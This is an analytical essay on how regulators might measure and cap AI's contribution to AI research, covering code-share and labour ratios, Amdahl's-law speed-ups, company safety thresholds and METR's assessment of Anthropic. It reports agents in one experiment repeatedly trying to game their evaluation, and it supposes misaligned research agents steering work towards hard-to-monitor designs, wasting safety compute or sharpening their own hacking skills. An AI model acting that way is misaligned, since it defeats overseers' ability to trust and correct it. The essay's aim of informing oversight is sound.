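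Some contributions involve no code. According to Infobae, an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said the main idea was the researcher's own, but it began to work well only after Codex, the company's coding agent, suggested a change. A measure based on the amount of code could leave out that suggestion while including any code Codex wrote to implement the idea.

Large totals can also exaggerate what AI has changed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have done without AI, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively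 useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If people do the same work as before and agents add a large amount of marginal work, AI's share rises steeply even though it has replaced nobody.

### What would have happened to a cap set in 2024

A 25% cap on AI-written code would have looked generous in late 2024, when AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. That share could have grown several times over without breaking the law. By May 2026, the company would have been at more than three times the limit, mostly from using AI for what had become ordinary programming.

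At a 90% share, Claude writes nine lines of code for every line from another source. A 25% limit would allow it only a third of a line. To comply now, Anthropic would have to discard about 96% of Claude's code unless people started writing much more. The discarded code would include the log messages and spelling corrections that the exception for trivial help was meant to protect. A limit on labour would have become outdated even faster. If it had been set at one agent-workday per human workday, OpenAI would have complied until about June 2026 and exceeded the limit threefold by mid-August.

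If the legislature raised the cap every year to keep up with normal practice, the cap would restrain very little. Percentages also become hard to interpret near the top of the scale. A rise from 90% to 95% looks small beside the earlier rise from almost nothing to 80%, yet it halves the part that AI did not write. Pistillo and colleagues think that code shares and agent-workdays are already saturated or soon will be. They point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, for which about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that was 110,000 agent-workdays, enough to make human labour negligible in any ratio of the two.

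A company would have easier ways to get under the cap than changing its research. Suppose it merges 900 lines from AI and 100 from people. If it also merges 2,700 lines generated by a conventional tool, AI's share falls from 90% to 24%. The company could also keep AI-written experiments in scripts outside the shared codebase, where much research already happens. Or its engineers could retype or lightly edit an AI assistant's suggestions, and tracking software might then count those lines as human-written.

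The other ratios are just as easy to manipulate. Moving more support staff into the research organisation would lower agent-workdays per researcher, running the same agents on faster chips would reduce their hours, and raising salaries would lower the capital share. Some of these changes have legitimate reasons, so an inspector would struggle to prove evasion even with full access to the accounts.

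Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. This makes its figures more believable, because nobody there has much to gain from inflating the count. A legal cap would give the company a reason to keep the count down, which would make the figures the cap relies on less reliable.

### The five examples by volume

Counting the typo in example (a) as one changed line is reasonable by itself, but a researcher can't tell from a cap on the company's total whether a particular change is legal. If the company is just under its limit, correcting the typo could put it over, while a rival with a lower share could legally let its agents redesign the training process. A regulator could exempt changes below ten lines, but that would also exempt the fix for the averaging bug if it took nine lines.

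In example (b), AI writes all of the hyperparameter-search function, so its share is 100% if the regulator counts only that file and almost zero if the regulator counts the whole codebase. In example (c), AI finds the bug and a person types the one-line correction, so AI's share of the code is zero even though it did the difficult part.

The faster kernel in example (d) shows how much measures of volume can differ. If the agent writes 200 versions of 300 lines each and the company merges the best one, the agent has produced 60,000 lines, but only 300 enter the codebase. A labour ratio includes the hours the agent spent on the discarded versions, while a code share leaves them out. Neither measures the 15% cut in training time.

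Measures of AI output could miss example (e), where an agent designs and runs 60 experiments overnight, even though it should be the easiest to catch. The agent may have merged no code by morning, because the researcher still has to decide whether to try its recommendations. Eight hours of this work count as one agent-workday, the same as eight hours of correcting typos. Spending on computing would reflect the 60 training runs, but it would be the same if a person had designed every one.

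### What the totals are still good for

The volume of AI output is better evidence of how a company works than of what any contribution achieved. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from low single digits to more than 90%, which leaves little doubt that its programmers' jobs have changed, even if the exact figure depends on the definition. Trends within one company are the most useful, provided it keeps the same definition and discloses any change. OpenAI says data on how much code its teams generate is easy to gather but hard to interpret, because the relationship between code volume and research progress is uncertain.

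The totals also indicate how much work there is to check. If an engineer merges eight times as much code but spends the same time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the review time. Anthropic has found that human review became a bottleneck as its output grew, and it now also uses an automated reviewer on proposed changes. A regulator could ask for the amount of AI-written code per hour of human review and use that ratio to decide where to inspect more closely.

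Measures of computing power can help show whether a restriction has worked. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the total hardly changed. Anyone who saw only the Astra figure would have thought research had slowed sharply.

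A volume threshold could also trigger a duty to report. A misleading number would do little harm there, as with the labelling rules in open-source projects. The largest developers would probably cross any reasonable threshold immediately, so the threshold would be most useful for identifying companies that had only recently begun to automate their research. A low total should not exempt a company from further questions, since an agent can make an important contribution without writing much code.

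## Drawing the line by how much AI speeds up progress

A regulator who fears an intelligence explosion is worried about how fast AI improves, so it makes sense to try measuring that speed directly. Under this test, a contribution is major if it makes AI capabilities improve noticeably faster, however little code it took. Finding the debugging flag that was crashing training jobs would probably count, while writing 10,000 lines of routine test code probably wouldn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written similar internal thresholds, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached its own.

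### Tasks, researchers and progress as a whole

A speed-up is how many times faster something goes with AI than without it, and it depends heavily on what you measure. Claude traced the debugging flag in two hours instead of two to three eight-hour days, a roughly tenfold speed-up for that task.

Some researchers report similar gains for their work as a whole. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Yet METR, which examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026, thinks Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

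METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because staff had put little effort into answering. But even if everyone had answered accurately, the gap between output and progress could be large. A researcher who finishes 12 times as many experiments may be running some of little value, and still has to wait for chips.

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate what the eightfold rise in code per Anthropic engineer implies for research, using assumptions that he says some of his colleagues dispute. The discussion of his essay includes a limiting case in which coding takes half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, so an eightfold rise would have to include a lot of code that skipped the other work. Research would have gained much less than the amount of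 code suggests.

### How trivial gains become major together

Computer engineers have a formula for the effect of speeding up only part of a job. Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on the limits of parallel computing gave it its name, and Pistillo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI research. Amdahl's law is:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the job used to take one unit of time, the part AI doesn't accelerate still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s.

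In a hypothetical research project of 1,000 hours, ten kinds of task, such as writing code, cleaning data and drawing charts, take 90 hours each (9% of the total), and AI can't help with the remaining 100 hours of work. If AI makes one kind of task ten times faster, those 90 hours become 9 and the project takes 919 hours. The overall speed-up is 1,000/919, or about 1.09. Even if AI did that kind of task instantly, the speed-up would only be 1.10, so a regulator could reasonably call the contribution trivial.

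If AI makes all ten kinds of task ten times faster, the project takes 190 hours, and the overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3.

| Kinds of task that AI speeds up | Hours the project takes | Overall speed-up | Gain from adding the latest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 919 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 5 | 595 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 9 | 271 | 3.7 | 30% |
| 10 | 190 | 5.3 | 43% |

Compounding a 9% gain ten times would give a speedup of less than 2.5 times. The actual speedup is more than twice that because each improvement saves the same 81 hours from a project that keeps getting shorter. Those hours are 8% of the original project but 30% of what is left when only one kind of task remains to be sped up.

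This is a problem for any rule that judges contributions one at a time. A rule that permitted every use of AI with an overall speed-up below 1.1 would permit each of the ten, and so could allow a fivefold acceleration. This could happen even if nobody split up work to evade the rule, because ten teams could each adopt a useful tool for their own reasons.

The gain from a tool also depends on the order in which a company adopts its tools. The same tool gives a gain of 9% if adopted first and 43% if adopted last, so a regulator couldn't give it a permanent rating. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that each step towards full automation is more profitable than the one before, which makes holding back increasingly expensive.

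Counting hours saved would avoid the problem of order, because every tool in the example saves 81 hours no matter when it is introduced. The regulator could add up the savings across the company and set a limit on the total. But somebody would have to know how long the work would have taken without AI, which becomes guesswork once nobody works without it.

The arithmetic also depends on three assumptions. One is that people do the tasks in sequence. If two tasks run side by side, speeding up the shorter one saves no time. Another is that the shares stay fixed, but researchers who can write code quickly tend to write more of it. The last is that computing power never holds up the work. Suppose the project also needs 1,000 hours of training runs that AI can't shorten. All ten improvements then cut the total from 2,000 hours to 1,190, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. Progress may also speed up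 less than the projects do, since the extra projects may yield less than the earlier ones did.

### The companies' own thresholds

A threshold for the whole company avoids the adding-up problem, because it counts the combined effect of every tool. Anthropic has the most detailed one, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for handling increasingly dangerous models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic would meet its threshold for automated research if it had a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it saw what the policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning two years of progress at the baseline pace in one year.

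Anthropic sets the baseline by considering both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. A doubling counts only if automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic also specifies that doubling the pace of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity, so a staff poll could not establish whether the pace had doubled.

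Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop its research. The company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search for threats from its employees and its own AI systems. It also plans to test more systematically whether its models are aligned, and to have outsiders review reports on its progress. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

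Earlier versions of the threshold were simpler. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions had become more specific by August 2026.

Anthropic's view of whether it has met the threshold has changed quickly. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models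 had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it disclosed in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first was only about Claude Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

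At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. It also delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He described the pre-training delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident.

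OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI self-improvement in its April 2025 version. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or from models improving by a whole generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and continuing at that pace for several months.

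Under that version, High requires stronger security, and Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The original framework, from 2023, treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below High in August 2025, long before its agents' running time overtook its researchers' working hours. The two levels are further apart than their names suggest, because High concerns the help a researcher gets, while one sign of Critical is a fivefold acceleration of progress, about what all ten tools in the example above achieve together.

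The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Either level calls for tighter security and a review of the safety case before large-scale use, including internal use. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

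The previous version, from February 2025, named 2020–2024 as the baseline period and also covered models that could cause such an acceleration but had not yet done so. Google DeepMind dropped both details, which made the baseline vaguer and limited the acceleration level to accelerations that have already happened. Anthropic, by contrast, counts a doubling that it either observes or expects.

### From productivity trials to the pace of progress

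The most rigorous way to measure a speed-up is a randomised trial. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. Before starting, they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

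The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still relevant, because companies rely on staff surveys. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing and METR's own earlier research on such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

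METR then had difficulty repeating its trial. In the follow-up, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. Many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. As a result, the follow-up probably understated the benefit. *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data under METR's efforts to improve how it assesses the acceleration of AI research.

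The more useful AI becomes, the harder it will be to find people willing to work without it, so the trials may become less reliable as regulators need them more. The trials also measure speed on individual tasks, and a company could get faster at every task in a trial without improving its models any sooner. Chan and colleagues similarly say that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and may not capture the friction of using AI in real work.

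In its assessment of Anthropic, METR looked at the pace of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created to combine scores on many tests into one number.

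The index uses a statistical method that puts models and tests on the same scale, so not every model has to take every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then compares the slopes. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8, and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash from that December scores 135.2. If the pace of progress doubled, a gain of that size would take three and a half months instead of seven.

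By this method, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

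METR also listed reasons to doubt its estimate. The index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

IFP noted that Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch AI's and METR's findings can both be right because they cover different models, tests and dates. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, including some that finished training between August and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models.

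Anthropic's internal scores also aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because few results connect the two sets of tests. A company may improve fastest on the skills its own tests measure. One company can also accelerate while the best publicly available models, taken together, improve at their usual pace.

The disagreement means that public tests may show an acceleration only after a company has used the faster models internally for months. Private scores would show it earlier, but a regulator would need access to them and a way to check them.

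### What would have happened without AI

Even a clear acceleration doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier acceleration, in which the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change dating to April 2024. The change coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. AI still wrote only a small percentage of Anthropic's code in late 2024, so the near-doubling probably came mostly from people finding better methods.

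Because progress had already accelerated earlier, the measured speedup also depends heavily on the baseline. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, almost exactly when Epoch's faster trend began. Against a 2022 to 2024 baseline, the industry's pace would have nearly doubled before AI did much of the research. Multiplying Epoch's 1.9 by METR's 1.9 would put today's pace at about 3.6 times that older baseline. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different indices and Epoch's covers more than one company.

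Computing power is the most obvious rival explanation for a speed-up. Companies train each generation of models with more of it, which would produce better models even if researchers worked no faster. But computing power was already growing steadily under the old trend, so it could explain the change only if it had started growing faster. METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic used for training did not. Other possible explanations remain, such as better methods, more staff or more chips for experiments. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

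METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it regards as very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would not yet apply. A rule like Anthropic's, which requires a doubling with AI as a substantial part of the cause, could apply if the total were slightly higher. Whether the same evidence puts the company over the line could therefore depend on how the legislature worded the attribution clause.

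Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. In principle the company could run an experiment by taking agents away from some teams for six months, but those teams would still benefit from AI through code and results shared by the others, and few companies would choose to slow down half their researchers. Estimates therefore depend on models, interviews and judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

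The evidence also arrives late. Researchers have to find an improvement, train a model with it and test the model before the gain shows up in an index, and they need several such models to establish a new trend. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before. Counting expected acceleration, as Anthropic does, is a reasonable response, but it replaces a measurement with a forecast. Greenblatt's estimate shows that even a well-informed forecast can be too low.

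The companies also do most of the measuring. Anthropic chose the index, holds most of the data and decides whether it has met its own threshold. It has reason to report rapid progress, which appeals to investors, but a legal limit would give it reason to report less. METR's visit was a serious attempt at an outside check, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a fair concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. A government inspector could see the same data in confidence, but would still have to decide what it meant.

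Some researchers doubt that any measurable limit would capture the danger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 objected that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less connected it is to the risk of an intelligence explosion. The paper also regards the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues as lagging proxies and asks what values would indicate too much risk.

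That objection is strongest against narrow measures, such as the time to complete a coding task. A measure of overall progress in capabilities tracks the danger more closely. Unlike a count of code or agents, it would also exclude safety work unless that work made models more capable, so a company would not have to ration AI help with monitoring or safety tests to stay below the limit.

### The five examples by speed

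Correcting the typo in example (a) does not affect the pace of progress, so a speed test correctly classifies it as trivial without a special exemption for small changes.

For the hyperparameter-search function in example (b), the regulator has to separate what the function achieves from what AI adds. The function might find settings that greatly improve the model, but the researcher could have written it without help, so AI's contribution is only the time saved. If writing it would have taken one hour of a 40-hour project and AI does it ten times faster, the overall speed-up is about 1.02. This answers Rushing's question about a function whose whole purpose is to improve a model, but only when someone would have written it anyway. If the researcher would have skipped the search without an assistant, some of the improvement also counts as AI's contribution.

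The averaging bug in example (c) is harder to classify. If a colleague would have noticed it the next morning, AI saved a day. If nobody would have noticed it for two years, and it was making every model worse, AI made a major contribution with a single observation. On the day of the fix, when a rule would have to apply, the researcher can't know which is true. Even later, the company could measure how much damage the bug did by comparing models trained with and without it, but not how long the bug would have gone unnoticed.

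Example (d), the faster kernel, suits this measure best. Engineers can time the training run with the old and new versions, and the 15% cut means runs go about 1.18 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.85). If training takes up 40% of the time needed to produce each new model, the whole cycle becomes about 1.06 times as fast. One such kernel is a modest contribution, but a few more like it would add up as Amdahl's law describes. The calculation leaves out what a human engineer would have done. If one would have written an equally fast kernel a month later, AI brought the benefit forward by only a month.

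In example (e), the agent runs 60 experiments in one night, which would take a researcher who could do five a day 12 working days. That comparison may overstate the speed-up. Each experiment takes about eight minutes, most of which may be training time that neither a person nor an agent can shorten, and the researcher could have used the search function from example (b) to run 60 planned experiments on the same chips. The agent does add the ability to choose each experiment in light of the last, but the value of this depends on whether the three recommended changes work in a larger model. If they all fail, the night's work added nothing to progress. If one of them works, the company may find out only several weeks later, after the agent has run for many more nights.

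## Drawing the line by who directs the research

A regulator could judge AI's contribution by how independently it works and how important its decisions are, rather than by how much it produces. A company could apply this test sooner than one based on results, because it knows the next morning who chose an agent's overnight experiments but may wait weeks to learn whether they improved anything. Under this test, a one-sentence decision by AI to study something new would be a larger contribution than ten thousand lines of code it wrote to detailed instructions, and only the decision would count as major.

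### Six levels of independence

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, offers a scale for the first half of this test. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. Its entry for research scientists in computing is too vague to be much help, with tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". The authors therefore drew up their own list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories. The category for running things, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large clusters of chips and keeping finished models available to users.

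They rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it. Anthropic and Apollo Research write these ratings as automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The table applies the scale to a hypothetical task in which an engineer must handle a sudden rise in a training run's error.

| Level | What AI does | How the engineer's task might go |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | The engineer finds the cause without AI |
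| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking things up, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what a warning message means |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the error for each source of data; the engineer checks it and makes the diagnosis |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | The engineer tells an agent to test the data, then the learning rate, and decides what the results mean |
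| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks the agent to find and fix the problem, then approves the fix |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent notices the rise at night, finds the cause and repairs the run |

The largest practical change comes between AL3, where the engineer decides what to check next, and AL4, where the engineer specifies the result and judges what the AI produces.

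But the levels measure independence, and an agent can be very independent in doing something unimportant. Repairing a training run at night without waking anyone is AL5 work, but it doesn't involve deciding what the company should study. The other half of the test needs a ranking of decisions, and Anthropic gives a simple one when it describes how its employees' work changes with experience. New employees carry out a task that somebody else has specified, such as repairing an export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic thinks Claude can now work out the approach when people supply the goal, but is still much weaker at choosing goals.

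Epoch AI's list includes some high-level decisions, such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project. So a regulator could set a maximum level for each task on the list, perhaps AL5 for monitoring a run and AL2 for choosing a research question.

### How Anthropic rated its own research

Anthropic has used the scale to build a prototype "R&D Automation Index". In August 2026, more than 90% of its AI research and development was at AL3 or above. Claude "led" 26% of the work, which leaves at least 64% at AL3, and Anthropic put none of the work it measured at AL5. The share Claude led was less than 1% in February. Soni gives the starting figure as 1% in March, and if both are right, nearly all of the rise took place in the five months from March to August.

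Anthropic did the rating itself, using Epoch AI's scale. According to Mint, it worked from internal records, including Slack messages, which people don't write to show who decided what. A note that Claude had fixed a data-loading problem could mean that an engineer asked for that exact fix, chose it from several Claude suggested, or found it already done. Denain, Kwon and Ho call even their own ratings "quite subjective". Outside raters could score a sample of the same records, which would at least show how often two people agree on a level.

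At AL4, people still make the initial request, supervise the work, correct its course and approve the result, but how much they do varies widely. A researcher who studies every intermediate result and one who glances at the final summary could both say they supervised the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require either of them to understand the work.

The request can also become very broad. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who thinks organisations adopt AI in a series of steps. At the last step, Claude starts most of the agents, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny said Anthropic was one step below this and pushing towards it. If a person only asks for a better model and approves the result, the work arguably still fits AL4, although AI has made almost every decision.

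The published descriptions of the top level don't match. Epoch AI's wording requires only that AI do a task from end to end with little or no human involvement. According to Mint, Anthropic describes an AL5 system as one that could identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. An agent that monitors training runs unaided could meet Epoch AI's description but not Anthropic's, because somebody else decided that the runs needed monitoring. OpenAI's agents already succeed at most such monitoring tasks on their own. Anthropic's demanding definition may therefore partly explain its finding that none of its measured work is fully autonomous.

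A law that allowed AI to collaborate on research but not to lead it would have affected almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and about a quarter of it by August. A law that banned only AL5 would have affected none of the measured work in either month.

### Carrying out work and making decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide research work into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing code and preparing data. Review includes checking agents' plans and results and watching agents for harmful behaviour. Decision-making consists of direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting means deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if they were mistaken, such as starting a costly training run, deploying a model or reducing the monitoring of agents.

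They think frontier developers have handed nearly all execution to AI and are quickly handing over review, and that people now look at only a tiny fraction of what agents do. Decision-making has shifted to AI the least, and senior staff such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still authorise the major steps.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that handing over these decisions would be a "step change" in the risk of losing control. A misaligned agent that only carries out instructions can damage its own task, but one that sets the agenda can misdirect a whole programme of research. For example, it could favour model designs that are hard for people to monitor, approve safety experiments that waste time and computing power, or use the company's chips to improve its own hacking skills. An agent with the power to authorise could also release another model without adequate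 safeguards.

They add that misalignment may be harder to notice in a high-level decision than in a narrow task. This seems right. An engineer can test whether a new kernel gives correct answers, but competent researchers often disagree about what to study next, so a harmful choice could look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

The argument is more convincing about how much damage an agent could do than about where the danger starts. Under this classification, an agent that supplies the reward signal for a training run is executing work. Even if people chose the question, designed the experiment and authorised the run, the agent could still pass a flaw to the next model, and a rule that covered only decision-making would not address that risk. Pistillo and colleagues accept that the risks could begin before companies hand over decisions.

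Sarma and colleagues at RAND have produced a narrower taxonomy of activity that bears on recursive self-improvement. They use two markers to describe what no disclosed system yet does: setting its own research agenda and designing its own successors. The first is close to direction-setting. The second concerns what the AI is building, which neither Epoch AI's levels nor Apollo Research's functions capture. For example, an agent could set its own agenda for improving a phone's speech recognition without designing its successor.

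Sarma and colleagues also list information that companies don't report systematically, including how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. The second would be close to an ideal measure of who directs the research, if anyone could collect it. But ideas are hard to trace, especially when a person has the main idea and an agent suggests the change that makes it work.

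Another way to classify self-improvement is by which parts of a system the AI may change. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists the parameters, the training data, the objective (what training rewards), the architecture and the code. Ordinary training changes only the parameters. A model that invents its own exercises also changes the data, and one that scores its own answers changes the objective too. Full recursive self-improvement would involve all five.

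This classification does pick out the reward signal, whoever directs the project. But a line there would be very strict. In 2025, Weston and Foerster of Meta described AI-made training data and AI judges as standard building blocks of frontier models.

### The overnight experiments with two different starting points

Example (e) is AL4 work because the agent designs and runs all 60 overnight experiments from a high-level request, and the researcher then decides whether to try its recommendations in a larger run.

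Anthropic published a real project of this kind in April 2026. The agents worked on a problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In the test, a small model taught a larger one which of two chat responses was better, and the researchers measured how much of the larger model's ability survived the poor teaching:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best score − teacher's score)

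The student's best score is the one it achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student reaches 70% and its best score is 80%, the method has recovered half of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's best score. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

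The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did research with little guidance. Each received a workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared their findings on a forum. They formed the hypotheses and designed the experiments themselves. People chose the problem and how to score it, which mattered because the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. The winning method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model far larger than the ones in the experiment.

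Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played. But Pistillo and colleagues count the choice of experiments as part of setting the direction, and the agents made that choice. So people kept control of the direction in Anthropic's sense of the word but gave up part of it in Apollo Research's. A law would have to say whether "direction" covers only the research question or also the experiments, because the broader reading would put example (e) over the line as it stands.

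Now suppose the researcher gives the agent the same computing power and the team's recent results, but no research question. The agent notices that the model does badly on long documents and decides to work on that problem. It picks a test to measure progress, runs 60 experiments and recommends three changes.

| | A person chooses the question | The agent chooses the question |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Researcher | Agent |
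| Measure of success | Researcher | Agent |
| Choice of the 60 experiments | Agent | Agent |
| Code and training | Agent | Agent |
| Decision on a larger run | Researcher | Researcher |
| Level in Epoch AI's wording | AL4 | AL5 for the night's work |
| Level in Anthropic's description | AL4 | Below AL5, because a person decides what happens next |

The agent may write as much code and use as many chips in both versions, so a measure of volume would be the same for both. The effect on progress could also be the same, or smaller in the second version if the agent picks a poor question. When the researcher set the task, they only have to check in the morning whether the error fell and whether the agent cheated. When the agent set it, the researcher must also judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the test measures anything useful. The agent may have passed over better questions,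 and a summary of its work might not mention them.

One night of this matters little, but over several months the agent's choices would determine which of the model's weaknesses received attention. The effect of those choices would also depend on the agent's resources. Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent that optimises kernels with the automated researcher that companies hope to build, and treat as especially important the computing power an agent can use at its own discretion. An agent free to study anything on a single chip could do less harm than one that pursues a narrow question on ten thousand chips.

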